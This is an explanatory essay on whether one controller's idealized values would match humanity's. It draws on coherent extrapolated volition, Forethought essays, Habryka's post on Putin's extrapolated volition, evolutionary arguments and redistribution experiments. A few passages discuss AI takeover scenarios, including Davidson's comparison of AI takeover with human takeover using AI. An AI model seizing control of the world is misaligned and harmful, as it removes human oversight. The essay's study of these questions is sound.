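# Whether One Person's Idealized Values Would Match Humanity's

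## What idealized values are, and what it would mean for one person's to match humanity's

A person's idealized values are what that person would want if they knew the relevant facts, had weighed the arguments and understood themselves. Philosophers worked with versions of this idea before anyone applied it to machines. John Rawls and Nelson Goodman described reflective equilibrium, in which a thinker adjusts general principles and particular judgments until they fit each other. John Harsanyi and Peter Railton developed ideal-advisor theories, which hold that a person's good is roughly what a fully informed version of them would recommend. Writers on artificial intelligence took up the idea because a very powerful machine that did exactly what people asked could give them things they would regret.

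Suppose that one person, the controller, commands an AI powerful enough to shape the whole future, and that the AI carries out what the controller would want after reflection. Reflection here means any process, real or imagined, that leads from someone's present values to their idealized ones. People differ a great deal in temperament, faith, politics and kindness. If reflection removes most of those differences, a person chosen at random would steer the future to much the same place as anyone else would. If the differences survive, the choice of controller determines what kind of future everyone gets.

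### Extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts from the difference between a decision and a volition. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is box A, but his volition is box B because he would have asked for that box had he known where the diamond was, so giving him box A would follow his words without helping him.

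Yudkowsky calls the idealized values that an AI works out on a person's behalf their extrapolated volition. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed, describes three ways the AI corrects a person's present wishes. First, it accounts for facts the person doesn't know. If a friend asks for orange juice and the refrigerator holds only lemonade, you bring the lemonade because the friend would want it if they knew. Second, it accounts for arguments the person hasn't considered. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family might drop the plan after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations over time. Third, it adds self-knowledge and some self-control. A campaigner who believes he wants green shoes outlawed out of the goodness of his heart would change his mind if a printout of his emotions showed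 him a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear them.

The lemonade case is easy because the friend would agree at once. The other corrections are harder to specify. Some inputs change a mind without giving it any reason to change (the Arbital entry gives the example of a pattern of rotating pixels that in effect hacks the brain), so the process needs a standard for telling valid arguments from other influences. In the Arbital entry, that standard is whatever the person would themselves endorse. Self-control raises a similar difficulty, since someone has to decide which parts of a person should govern the others. The calculation also starts from a particular person's mind at a particular moment, and nothing in the definition guarantees that two people would get the same result.

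Idealization may not give a single result even for one person. Yudkowsky used "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated volition to the present self. At short distance, the person would readily agree with it. At medium distance, they would first need long education and argument, and at long distance they would find it incomprehensible. He used "spread" for cases in which the extrapolation is unpredictable or random. He thought that if several copies of Fred, a hunter-gatherer, were each given years of education, they would probably end up designing different AIs. If chance alone can lead the same person to quite different conclusions, some of the difference between a controller's idealized values and everyone else's would also appear between two idealizations of the same controller.

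### Coherent extrapolated volition and the reasons for including everyone

Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), is that an AI act on whatever the extrapolated volitions of existing people agree on, rather than serve one person. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example that nearly everyone, on reflection, would want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, so the AI prevents that. People might never agree on pizza toppings, so it leaves those alone. The majority doesn't always prevail, because a strong and settled preference held by 10 percent of people can block a weak and confused one held by 60 percent. Ruling a future out also takes less consensus than steering towards a particular one.

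Humanity here means everyone now alive, including young children and members of tribes that have never heard of AI. The dead and other mammals are left out, on the reasoning that if the living would care about them on reflection, humanity's idealized values will already protect them.

Yudkowsky's reasons for including everyone are mostly fairness and keeping the peace. He wrote that the programmers are "ordinary shmucks" with no claim to a bigger say than anyone else, and that a project that favoured its own members would give everyone else a motive to fight over it. He made the case with a thought experiment in which al-Qaeda programmers, skilled and cautious enough to build such an AI, ask what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew in the same position. He would reject "Study the Qur'an". The only advice with a chance of working is advice they would be willing to follow too,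 which is to distrust one's present self, extrapolate, and include the whole world, since he would never agree to include only Islam.

The argument for extrapolating everyone holds whether or not people's values are alike. Arbital calls it unlikely that every human being has the same underlying moral questions, but still argues for including everyone. Alice may expect her extrapolated volition to differ from Bob's, but she can't give Carol a reason to use Alice's alone unless she can show that it is closer to Carol's than Bob's is. Extrapolating everyone is then the obvious option for them all to agree on. If anything, the argument matters most when values diverge, because people whose idealized values matched would have little to fight about. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that only 20 percent of people care about niceness in a way that survives extrapolation, and that the rest would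 allow anyone with a computer to create innocent minds and torture them. Support for CEV is therefore no evidence that one person's idealized values would match humanity's, since some people support it because they fear a mismatch.

A reader's comment under the Arbital entry disputes that equal weight for every living person is the natural settlement. Others could propose weighting people by their present influence, or counting everyone who has ever lived. Equal weights would also take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator, so they seem a poor way to stop powerful people from fighting. The objection weakens the claim that equal weights would keep the peace more than it weakens the claim that they are fair.

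### Three tests of a match

"Match" can mean at least three things. People who argue about convergence, the tendency of people with different present values to arrive at nearly the same idealized values, often switch between these meanings.

Under the strictest test, the ranking test, two people match if their idealized values put all possible futures in the same order. People with similar psychology can still fail it. Two men who each want their own family to rule the world have the same kind of wish, but each ranks a future ruled by his own family above one ruled by the other's.

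The share test looks at what a person would lose by living under someone else's choice. Let V be the value of a future by some person's idealized values, on a scale where zero is a future with nothing worthwhile in it. The share is then

V(the future the controller would choose) ÷ V(the best feasible future).

*No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, measures a future's value as a share of the value of the best feasible future. It calls a future "mostly-great" if that share is at least 50 percent and "near-best" if it is at least 90 percent. The essay applies this measure to the value of the future as such, but the measure works equally well from one person's standpoint.

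The tolerability test is much weaker, requiring only that the controller's future be acceptable to other people's idealized selves. Arbital describes a similar check on CEV, in which extrapolated versions of the people who contributed to the AI project cast a single up-or-down vote on the future that everyone's volitions would produce. They can't bargain for something better, only reject an outcome that is too horrible to allow. In the tolerability test, everybody else would judge the controller's future instead. The voters have to be idealized versions of people because present reactions are a poor guide. Yudkowsky pointed out that many Americans of 1800 would have recoiled from the America of 2000, some of them partly because slavery had been abolished.

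The tests can give different results. Suppose the controller's favourite future is A. Ben prefers B, which he values at 100, but he values A at 95, so he and the controller fail the ranking test even though Ben loses very little. Carla values her own favourite at 100 and A at 2, so by her values nearly everything achievable is lost. Yet A could be a peaceful world in which Carla lives a long and pleasant life. The missing value may lie in distant galaxies that could have been filled with something she prizes and the controller does not. A commenter in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against picturing such low-scoring futures as barren, because even our own world with all its pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible.

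Passing the ranking test guarantees a full share, but a full share does not guarantee passing the ranking test. Passing the tolerability test is almost no evidence about the size of the share. A finding that most people on reflection dislike cruelty, for instance, bears on tolerability but leaves the size of the share unknown. Anyone who claims that idealized values match, or that some trait makes them differ, needs to specify which test they are using.

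### Whose values count as humanity's

"Humanity's values" is also ambiguous. It could mean a typical person's idealized values or some combination of everyone's. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a combination, and he mentioned extrapolating an "idealized generic human" only as something to try if CEV failed. He also noted that a solution that suits the group as a whole may not be any individual's best choice.

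Suppose the typical person, even after reflection, cares only mildly about how animals are treated, while a minority cares intensely and hardly anyone would gain much from hurting them in a world of plenty. Arbital argues that a combination of everyone's values that counts strength of feeling would protect the animals. A typical person in sole control might not. Yudkowsky suggested that a combination would also cancel out the hostility between Israelis and Palestinians, while the goodwill of people who love everyone would add up. If a single controller came from one side of such a conflict, nobody else's values would cancel their hostility, though reflection might remove it. So a controller could match the typical person's idealized values without matching the combination of everyone's.

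There is also more than one way to combine people's values. In a note added to the Arbital entry in 2023, Yudkowsky credited Thomas Cederborg with spotting a flaw in one candidate, a negotiation in which each person's fallback is a small chance of becoming dictator. Suppose 1 percent of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell would be 100 times as bad as a heaven is good. If the negotiation fails, the expected value for the others is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, so they would hand over almost the whole future to avoid the risk. How closely a controller's values match humanity's may therefore depend on the rule used to combine people's values.

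### What a controller would want and what a controller would do

The thought experiment assumes that the AI acts on the controller's idealized values. A real controller would have to choose that arrangement, and could instead have the AI carry out whatever they want today, or reject the conclusions they would reach on reflection because those conclusions seemed alien. Even if everyone would want the same things on reflection, the person in charge might not act on those values.

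In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask whether, in reasonably good circumstances, most people with power would both come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it. If so, they write, even a global dictatorship would have a good chance of ending well, since the dictator would work out what is valuable, come to care about it and mostly succeed in bringing it about. They learned from comments on their drafts that "a surprising number of readers" believed this.

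They themselves expect reflection to lead different people to different conclusions, and they think bargains between groups with different values offer more hope. Concentrated power reduces that hope, because a handful of rulers are less likely to include anyone with the right moral views. Their standard is also more demanding than a match with humanity, since it requires people to converge on the correct view, not just agree with each other. They do discuss the narrower position that humans would converge with one another while aliens and AIs would not. They call it commonly held and think their arguments make it less plausible.

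Another response is that the subject is a distraction. Yudkowsky himself wrote in a 2004 paper that arguing over what a friendly AI should aim at is "easy, fun, and distracting". He argued that the designer's intentions make no difference without a technical way to give an AI a chosen goal, and he expected careless designers of every political view to produce an AI that filled the solar system with something worthless. On his mailing list, he charged people to speculate about CEV's results, from $10 for two days to $1,000 for a permanent pass. His argument has some force as advice about what to work on first, but he concedes in the same paper that a project can fail just as completely at the last step, the choice of goal.

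Which problems to work on first also depends partly on whether one person's idealized values would match humanity's. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards the view that an AI seizing the world would be less bad than a person using AI to do so, in part because the sort of person who would seize it is probably worse than average. A commenter on the LessWrong version noted that the value of learning to control AI therefore depends on how the average future under human control compares with the average future under an AI's. Another commenter replied that people on the forum had already considered this and concluded that human takeover was probably better.

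## The argument that shared human nature makes idealized values nearly the same

People disagree fiercely about right and wrong, so anyone who expects people's idealized values to match has to explain why. The usual explanation is that humans share one moral standard but make different mistakes in applying it. If so, reflection would remove the mistakes and lead people to agree.

### Being wrong about one's own morality

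Yudkowsky set out this account in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), a reply to the philosopher Richard Chappell. On Yudkowsky's theory, when Bob says abortion is wrong, his statement is true if his morality prohibits abortion. Chappell objected that this makes disagreement impossible. If Bob is only reporting what his morality prohibits, Sally doesn't contradict him when she says abortion isn't wrong, because nobody disputes what Bob's morality prohibits.

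Yudkowsky answered that people can dispute what Bob's morality implies about abortion, because Bob himself can be mistaken about it. He pictured a morality as a compact set of instructions that produces verdicts, rather than as a list of verdicts. He compared it to a Turing machine, an idealized computer that follows a small table of rules. One such machine has only six states and two symbols, yet the number of 1s it writes before it stops is 1,440 digits long. A person could read the whole table and have no idea what the machine would print. Similarly, Bob has the instructions, but he has to work out what they imply about abortion, and he can get it wrong.

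Several kinds of error could mislead him. He might believe something false, such as that fetuses are aware of the outside world. Correcting this would change which policies he favours but not what he ultimately cares about. He might have defined personhood while confused about consciousness, in which case a better understanding would change even his general rules for which beings matter in themselves. He might be under an influence that he rejects. Yudkowsky's Bob grew up Christian and no longer thinks that his upbringing should count, but it still sways his judgment about abortion. Or he might think that God's word determines what is right, and so hold many rules that he would drop if he gave up that belief.

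Sally could make the same errors. Yudkowsky wrote a version of their argument in which both are implausibly sophisticated. Each thinks most humans would come to agree with him or her after learning the same facts and hearing the same arguments. They also admit that they might not mean the same thing by "wrong", since neither can inspect their whole standard. Bob is satisfied if the two standards match "up to the third decimal place", or closely enough to give the same answer on abortion. In that case at least one of them has made a mistake, and reflection should in principle reveal who.

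Yudkowsky allowed that Bob's and Sally's standards might give different answers even after every correction. In that case, they only think they disagree, and they have no more to argue about than a machine built to make paperclips and a machine built to make pencils. He advised against assuming this of other humans, and thought that even a psychopath shares our standard if, fully informed, he would take a pill that made him care about others. This is sound advice for arguing with people, but it isn't evidence of how often human standards match. The case of Bob and Sally shows that people can disagree fiercely and still share a standard. People with different standards may also agree today because they have made the same mistake, and disagree once both have corrected it.

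Commenters on the post offered cases that look like real differences in values. One doubted that a gay person who knew all the facts would take a pill to change their sexual orientation. Another avoided steak because cows may feel pain and fear death, and asked whether facts about cattle brains could bring him and a meat-eater to agree. The meat-eater replied that he accepted the facts and still thought eating steak was a good idea. Another commenter said that his highest goal was his own happiness, and that long moral conversations with a few people had ended with both sides deciding that their premises were too far apart. None of these people had reflected in anything like the idealized sense, so the cases don't refute a shared standard, but they do suggest that agreeing on the facts is sometimes not enough.

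### Why evolution would give everyone the same mental parts

Yudkowsky's reason for expecting human minds to be alike comes from evolution. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), he considered complex adaptations, the parts of a body or brain that need many genes working together. Evolution builds them one gene at a time. Suppose gene B is useful only to someone who also has gene A. While A is rare, most people who inherit B gain nothing from it, so natural selection hardly favours B. B starts to spread only once nearly everyone has A. The other genes in a population are part of each gene's environment, and Yudkowsky compared B to a fur coat, which is an advantage only where the weather is reliably cold.

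After B, further genes C and D evolve that also depend on A. A mutation that would have improved A alone may now break the others, so A tends to stay as it is. Some genes that direct the development of human embryos have recognisable counterparts in fruit flies. Yudkowsky concluded in the same post that, at any moment, natural selection involves a small amount of variation on top of a much larger base shared by the whole species, and that the same holds for the complex adaptations of the human brain.

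Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, had reached the same conclusion from the way sexual reproduction works. Each parent passes on a random half of their genes, so genes that work only together would be separated within a few generations unless nearly everyone carried all of them. In a hypothetical case where a mental faculty needs ten genes and half the population carries each one, independently of the others, the chance that a given person has all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. If 99 percent of people carry each gene, the chance is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. Tooby and Cosmides used this argument to reconcile a universal human nature with the fact that every person is genetically unique.

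If sympathy, anger and a sense of fairness are complex adaptations, almost everyone has them. The LessWrong wiki entry *human universal* adds that people in every known culture seem to experience joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise, and that the anthropologist Donald Brown listed over a hundred traits found in every culture studied. The argument for convergence then holds that a moral standard is made out of these faculties, so people who share them should reach similar verdicts once their mistakes are gone.

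### Differences of degree

That last step is the weak one, because the genetic argument concerns whether a person has a faculty, not how strong it is. Even according to the wiki entry, each member of a species has only "some version" of a complex adaptation. Human legs all follow one plan but differ in length, because many genes can each add or remove a little without spoiling the plan. Two people could likewise both have sympathy and resentment, with sympathy dominant in one and resentment in the other. Brown's list isn't evidence of equal strength either, since a trait can occur in every culture and still be weak in many members of each.

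Kaj Sotala made a related reply in *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010), drawing on *The 10,000 Year Explosion* by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending. Cochran and Harpending grant that people have probably not had time to evolve new complex adaptations since they began leaving their ancestral environment some 50,000 years ago. But minor adaptations can spread fast and have powerful effects. They were writing about differences between populations, but for one controller's idealized values to diverge from humanity's, individuals need only differ enough in the strength of common motives.

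Selection can also preserve variety. A commenter on LessWrong gave the ratio of men to women as an example. When men are scarce, parents of sons tend to have more grandchildren, and when women are scarce, parents of daughters do, so neither sex takes over. He suggested that callous people might persist in a similar way, doing well while they are too rare for others to recognise and badly once they are common. *The Evolution of Specialised Minds*, published by Cambridge University Press, notes that evolutionary psychologists have sometimes dismissed personality differences as noise around one best design. It proposes instead that some of these differences, including some that shade into mental illness, come from an adaptive process of specialisation. Both ideas are hypotheses, but if either is right, people reflecting on their values would have no general reason to treat the differences as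 errors.

Even a difference of degree can lead to a low score on the share test. Suppose two people each value only art and wilderness, and each galaxy can hold one or the other. The controller gives art a weight of 0.6 and wilderness 0.4, and the other person reverses the weights. If value adds up from galaxy to galaxy, the controller fills every galaxy with art. The other person then gets 0.4 per galaxy where 0.6 was possible, a share of 67 percent. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the share drops to 11 percent. In both cases the two people have the same motives in different proportions. Universal adaptations therefore make a total mismatch between two humans unlikely, but the mismatch could still be large.

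### Agreement reached through argument

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith claimed, based on his view of what reason requires, that fully rational people would converge in their desires. He replied to sceptics who point to moral disagreement that people already agree firmly about a good deal, and that argument has helped remove disagreements that once looked as firm as today's. He added that the disagreements that now look hopeless often have causes, such as ignorance or poor reasoning, which would not affect fully rational people.

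The second reply matters most, and Patrick Hassan examines it closely in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*. Smith's evidence is the growing agreement about slavery, workers' rights, women's rights and democracy. He reasoned that since moral argument tends to bring people to agree, we can expect them to agree under ideal conditions too. He thought the best explanation of this tendency was that people were discovering moral truths that are far from obvious. In 2016, Michael Huemer added war, torture, execution and colonisation to the list, and described the trend as thousands of years old and faster in the last two centuries.

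Hassan accepts, for the sake of argument, that people have come to agree in the past, but questions why they did. Past agreement supports Smith only if people met a sound argument, recognised it as sound and changed their minds for that reason. Often they may have changed their minds for other reasons. A gifted or attractive speaker can persuade people to accept a bad argument. Hassan mentions an experiment in which young Chinese men were more likely to accept an unfair offer when an attractive woman made it. People also conform. In a 1936 study, Muzafer Sherif projected a spot of light in a dark room so that it seemed to move. Individuals at first saw very different movements, but their judgments converged when they had to describe them to a group.

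Unequal power is probably the most serious of Hassan's alternative explanations for moral agreement. He cites David Sobel's remark that moral arguments have often been "addressed to those poorly positioned to object". When one people occupies another's land, the occupied can lose the schools, institutions and standing that sustained their moral outlook. An observer a century later would find agreement and might credit it to debate.

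In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that past moral progress can be used to predict the future. They suggest that liberal values may have spread in one large, accidental wave. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be far more authoritarian. Or liberal values may have spread because they suit post-industrial societies, in which case their success is a poor guide to an age when human labour has no economic value. Or countries may have conformed to gain trade and avoid war. They also point out that many past gains came because mistreated groups protested, organised and went on strike, whereas chickens can't do this and people might design digital minds that never complain.

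Nobody has separated the past agreement that came from good arguments from the agreement that came from pressure, and Hassan concludes that doing so would take a real history of morality. The objection weakens Smith's prediction but does not show that it is false. Smith's appeal to moral truth matters less to the question of the controller than it did to him. Bernard Williams, whom Hassan quotes, thought that human beings might well converge in their ethical outlook even though no moral facts guided them there. If so, a controller's values would match everyone else's just as well as if they had all discovered a truth.

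### Present agreement on health, wealth and freedom

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, and then reject, a more direct argument that starts from how much people already agree. People with very different worldviews want health, wealth and autonomy, and many of their remaining disagreements are about facts. For instance, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Perhaps, then, humans already share nearly all of their basic values, and reflection would only need to resolve small differences.

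Their first objection is that health, wealth and autonomy are useful for almost any goal. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter both want people to be healthy, though neither values health for itself. They can work together as long as there are diseases to cure, but they would disagree in a civilisation that could design lives in detail. As a life was redesigned to contain more and more pleasure, it might become uniform bliss with hardly any preferences left, and it might be getting worse by the second person's standard.

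People also have strong reasons to conform, or at least to appear to. Unusual moral views bring disapproval and make trade and cooperation harder, and outward conformity often ends up changing what people believe. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against it after intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons today disapprove of the practice. Britain pressed other countries to give up slavery, and Germany and Japan embraced democratic values after losing World War II. Someone who controlled a decisively powerful AI would no longer need others' approval or trade, so agreement that depended on those pressures could disappear.

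MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two walkers who leave the same spot and go 10 metres in any direction are still close together, but that is no sign that they will be close after 100 miles. Two people may also agree on their top priorities, such as curing disease and ending extreme poverty, but much further down their lists come to a choice that secures a near-best future for one and rules it out for the other.

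People can agree that health is good without caring about everybody's health. Like the two men who each want their own family to rule the world, they can agree on what makes a life go well and still fight over who gets to have such a life. Present agreement is better evidence that one person's idealized values would pass the tolerability test than that they would match humanity's. If most people, on reflection, would still want those around them to be healthy and free, then most controllers would leave others with lives they could accept, whatever happened to the distant galaxies.

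### Whether Vladimir Putin's extrapolated volition would be bad

In April 2026, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, applied the argument to a hard case in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (Habryka, 2026), where "CEV" means one person's extrapolated volition. He argues against the belief that the traits people call evil would make someone's extrapolated volition worse than that of a random non-human mammal, or of a present-day language model left to itself. He expects most animals and AI systems to end up far from human values, and allows that humans might diverge radically too.

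Habryka's main reason is that much of what dictators do comes from their situation. A ruler who depends on a small coalition has to buy off cronies, crush rivals and fake elections, whether or not he wants to. Habryka doubts that Putin values any of this for itself. He thinks that if Putin didn't need to hold on to power, he would still have friends, people he loves, a sense of beauty and a wish to see his country prosper. Habryka also thinks that people exaggerate how evil foreign leaders are and that high office selects mostly for competence. He guesses that Putin is at about the 90th percentile for evil.

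Habryka then considered how such a future could still be terrible. One fear is mass suffering as a by-product, like factory farming spread across the cosmos. He replied that the ideal cow for meat production is a mass of fat and muscle cells with no mind, and that something designed purely for one purpose would seldom retain the capacity to suffer. Where it did, a tiny amount of concern would be enough to prevent the suffering. The other fear is revenge. A ruler who hated Bob could have him and thousands of other enemies tortured on Earth forever, but Habryka thinks the rest of the universe could hold enough good to outweigh this. To outweigh that good, the ruler would have to create new victims by the trillion, and Habryka thinks people who would want that are very rare.

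Many commenters disagreed. Thane Ruthenis argued that some people enjoy power over others for its own sake, and that some want a despised group to exist so that it can suffer. A zealot might still want a hell after losing his faith, because hell had become part of his idea of justice. Ruthenis also doubted that a selfish ruler would care about filling the universe. Such a ruler might use its resources to prolong his own life and keep a small circle of subjects at his mercy, producing as much terror as flourishing. Ruthenis rated Putin's control of a powerful AI as worse than human extinction. Habryka replied that nearly everyone wants children, and wants their children to have children, which would eventually fill the universe. He also thought that few people who understood the world would keep believing falsehoods that mattered.

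Another commenter worried more about indifference than cruelty. Most people's moral concern has limits, and if a ruler's limits survived reflection, the suffering of some group would not matter to him. The commenter hoped that most people would widen their concern once scarcity and ignorance were gone, but saw no reason why more knowledge and intelligence would make a psychopath start caring. Habryka answered that an indifferent ruler would have no reason to create beings he didn't care about. The commenter suggested some possible reasons, such as food production or a taste for authentic wilderness in which animals suffer. This objection seems stronger than the one about sadism because it requires only that an ordinary limit on concern survive reflection.

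Zach Stein-Perlman thought Putin would probably not reflect. Others added that he could make himself more intelligent without ever examining his values, or could lock them in. Habryka found it hard to believe this would last for centuries, since staying the same that long would take deliberate effort. He conceded that in most worlds where Putin came to power, the outcome would be much dumber than what Putin's extrapolated volition would choose.

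The discussion produced a little historical evidence on whether rulers improve once they no longer have to fight for power. One critic said that Stalin and the Kim dynasty in North Korea became more brutal and stranger once nobody could check them. In the comments on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), a reply posted in May, someone who had looked at hereditary rulers with fairly comfortable lives thought that about half had ruled well and that nobles had controlled the rest. Another commenter wondered whether that was only the old story of the good king with bad advisers. These are impressions of a few cases, and none of the rulers had unlimited resources or an honest superhuman adviser. Still, the example of Stalin counts against the idea that removing the need to fight for power is enough to make rulers better.

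Habryka said he was more than 90 percent confident about Putin, but his figures are guesses about the private wishes of a man he was judging from a distance. His standard is also low, because he compares Putin's future with an empty universe or one shaped by inhuman values. He says Putin's future would be worse for him than one from his own extrapolated volition. Even if Habryka is right, the future he describes could give other people only a small share of what they value, and a ruler who tortured thousands of enemies forever might also fail the tolerability test.

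### Yudkowsky's own limit

Yudkowsky's claim has always been weaker than the argument that others build on it. In 2008 he accepted that some psychopaths might refuse his pill however much they learned, and he had his characters Bob and Sally admit that their standards might be impossible to reconcile. A commenter under Habryka's post, who was unsure and reporting second-hand, thought that Yudkowsky now seems to disavow the psychological unity of humankind and expects some people's extrapolated volition to be nothingness, because they hate suffering so much more than they like flourishing. The Arbital entry on coherent extrapolated volition is firmer, and treats it as unlikely that all human beings embody the same moral questions.

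## Which parts of a moral outlook reflection can correct

Reflection can make people's moral outlooks converge only where something in them is open to correction. A moral outlook includes at least factual beliefs, inferences, basic concerns, and standards for what counts as a good argument. For example, a woman might oppose a law that would let doctors help terminally ill patients die. Her factual belief is that relatives would pressure old people into using it, and she infers from this that the law would endanger vulnerable people. Protecting vulnerable people is one of her basic concerns, because she cares about it for its own sake. Her standards of argument include trusting court records over rumours, and perhaps scripture over both.

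### What reflection does to each part

Factual beliefs are the easiest part to correct. An AI that knew how often relatives apply such pressure could tell her, and if she and an opponent disagreed only about that number, this would settle their disagreement. If even the AI were unsure, it could give them both the same odds. Differences in factual belief should therefore disappear, as long as both people accept the same evidence.

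People also draw conclusions that don't follow from what they believe. Hassan cites Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that people are bad at noticing and fixing inconsistencies in their own beliefs, so there are probably many such mistakes for reflection to correct. Someone might hold that pain is bad whoever feels it, and also that the pain of pigs doesn't matter. If she reflected, she would see that she can't keep both views, but she could consistently drop either one. One person might give up pork, and another might decide that only human pain ever mattered to her.

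Arbital has a lighter example of the same problem. Someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No ranking fits all three choices. An AI could provide whichever topping the person picks when offered all three at once, or the one they would enjoy most. It could also explain that the preferences are circular and ask again, though according to the entry, the answer might vary wildly with how the AI explains it.

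Basic concerns are what a person cares about for its own sake, and how strongly, once their factual mistakes are corrected. Reflection can show that something is not a basic concern after all. A man who thinks he values thrift for itself may discover that he was only afraid of poverty, and lose interest in thrift once he is safe. But if a person's concern doesn't rest on a mistake, learning more gives them no reason to drop it. People probably have many such concerns. Arbital mentions the philosopher William Frankena's list of ends-in-themselves, which starts with life, health, pleasure and happiness, has 25 more items, and is surely incomplete. Two people could care about everything on the list but weight the items differently.

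Standards of argument are harder to correct because reflection relies on them to correct everything else. Arbital gives the example of two honest scientists whose estimates of the electron's mass differ by a factor of a million. Neither wants an AI programmed with the other's figure or a compromise. They can still agree on an AI that works out the mass from the evidence, using probability theory and a preference for simple explanations, because they already share standards for settling the question. People arguing about ethics may not share such standards. One person treats a strong feeling that an act is wrong as evidence against any theory that permits it, while another dismisses the feeling as a leftover from evolution. Each can use some of their standards to revise others, but neither can evaluate all of them without relying on some.

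### A worked example

A simple model shows how factual beliefs and basic concerns combine. A person's verdict on a policy is the sum, over all their concerns, of the weight of each concern times the effect they believe the policy would have on it:

verdict = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …

Here w is a weight, e is a believed effect between −1 and +1, and a positive total means support.

Suppose A and B are considering the assisted-dying law, and each has two concerns, relief of suffering and protection from abuse. A weights them 0.6 and 0.4, and believes that the law would do a great deal to relieve suffering (+0.8) and slightly weaken protection (−0.2). B weights them 0.4 and 0.6, and expects little relief (+0.2) and a lot of abuse (−0.8). Their verdicts are:

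A: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × (−0.2) = +0.40

B: 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × (−0.8) = −0.40

Now suppose that both learn the true effects, which are +0.5 on relief and −0.5 on protection:

A: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = +0.10

B: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.10

The gap between them shrinks from 0.80 to 0.20, so factual mistakes caused three quarters of it. But A still supports the law and B still opposes it. If their weights cannot change, this is what Hassan calls a fundamental disagreement, one that persists among rational, open-minded people who know all the relevant non-moral facts.

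With these weights, A supports the law if the harm to protection is less than 1.5 times the relief, while B supports it only if the harm is less than two thirds of the relief. They will agree once they know the facts unless the harm turns out to be between two thirds and 1.5 times the relief, in which case they will disagree however much they learn.

Correcting factual beliefs can also push people apart. Suppose A and B both first believe that the law would relieve suffering (+0.5) and have no effect on protection from abuse. Their verdicts are +0.30 and +0.20, so both support it. When they learn that the true effect on protection is −0.5, their verdicts become +0.10 and −0.10. The gap between them has doubled, and B now opposes the law while A still supports it.

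A controller with a powerful AI would have better options than this law, such as curing the pain, which A and B would both welcome. But the weights A and B give to different goods would still matter wherever more of one good meant less of another.

### Experiments that correct people's facts

How much real disagreement comes from factual mistakes is partly an empirical question. *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution* (Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues, 2015) tested how far information about inequality changes Americans' political views. Between January 2011 and August 2012, the researchers surveyed about 4,000 people online and gave a randomly chosen group a short interactive lesson. People in this group entered their household income and saw where it placed them in the national distribution, and what they would have earned if growth since 1980 had benefited all income groups equally.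 They also learned that economic growth had been faster in periods when top tax rates were high, and that only the largest 0.1 percent of estates pay estate tax. The control group answered the survey questions without the lesson.

The lesson made people more likely to see inequality as a very serious problem, but it barely changed most of their policy views. In the control group, 29 percent called inequality a very serious problem. The lesson raised that share by 10 percentage points, about 36 percent of the gap between liberals (41 percent) and conservatives (13 percent). The tax rate that respondents wanted for the richest 1 percent rose by less than one percentage point, from about 30 percent, compared with a gap of about 10 points between liberals and conservatives. Support for higher taxes on millionaires rose by 5 points, and support for a higher minimum wage by about 3. The lesson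 had no significant effect on support for food stamps and almost none on how people planned to vote.

The estate tax was the exception. Only 17 percent of the control group wanted to raise it, compared with about 53 percent of those who received the lesson. A month later, the researchers questioned 145 respondents again, and 58 percent of the effect remained. Respondents had been badly misinformed about this tax. In a follow-up survey, only 12 percent of the control group knew what share of people who die are subject to it.

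That follow-up also separated the effect of the fact from the effect of its presentation. Some respondents saw the original slide, which had a picture of a mansion and a line about the tax helping to "level the playing field". Others saw four dry sentences about who pays. The dry version taught the fact slightly better but raised support by only 11 points, compared with 29 for the original. The extra 18 points might come from a good argument about equal opportunity that people hadn't considered, or from an emotional nudge. Anyone idealizing these respondents would have to decide which, because reflection should keep the effect of the argument and discard the effect of the nudge.

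Small effects on policy views don't prove that the remaining disagreement is about basic concerns. The lesson didn't address other relevant beliefs, and it made people trust the government less. In another experiment, Kuziemko and colleagues asked respondents questions designed to remind them of lobbyists and the Wall Street bailout. This lowered both trust in government and support for nearly all anti-poverty programmes. Someone can become more worried about inequality and still oppose government action because they expect politicians to waste or steal the money, which is a factual belief. When the researchers showed people concretely what the minimum wage and food stamps provide for a poor family, support for most anti-poverty programmes rose.

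The results also give little evidence on whether information brings liberals and conservatives closer. Kuziemko and colleagues compared the average change with the size of the gap between the two groups, which doesn't measure how much the gap shrank. On the estate tax, the average change was twice as large as the gap, but if both groups moved by the same amount, they ended up as far apart as before. In the model, A and B could both learn that a tax would do more good than they thought, and both become more favorable to it without their verdicts getting any closer.

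The researchers chose information they expected to increase support for redistribution, so the lesson was not a balanced account of the facts. The respondents were younger and more liberal than Americans in general. Twenty percent of the group that received the lesson dropped out, compared with 9 percent of the control group, though the people who finished looked similar in both groups.

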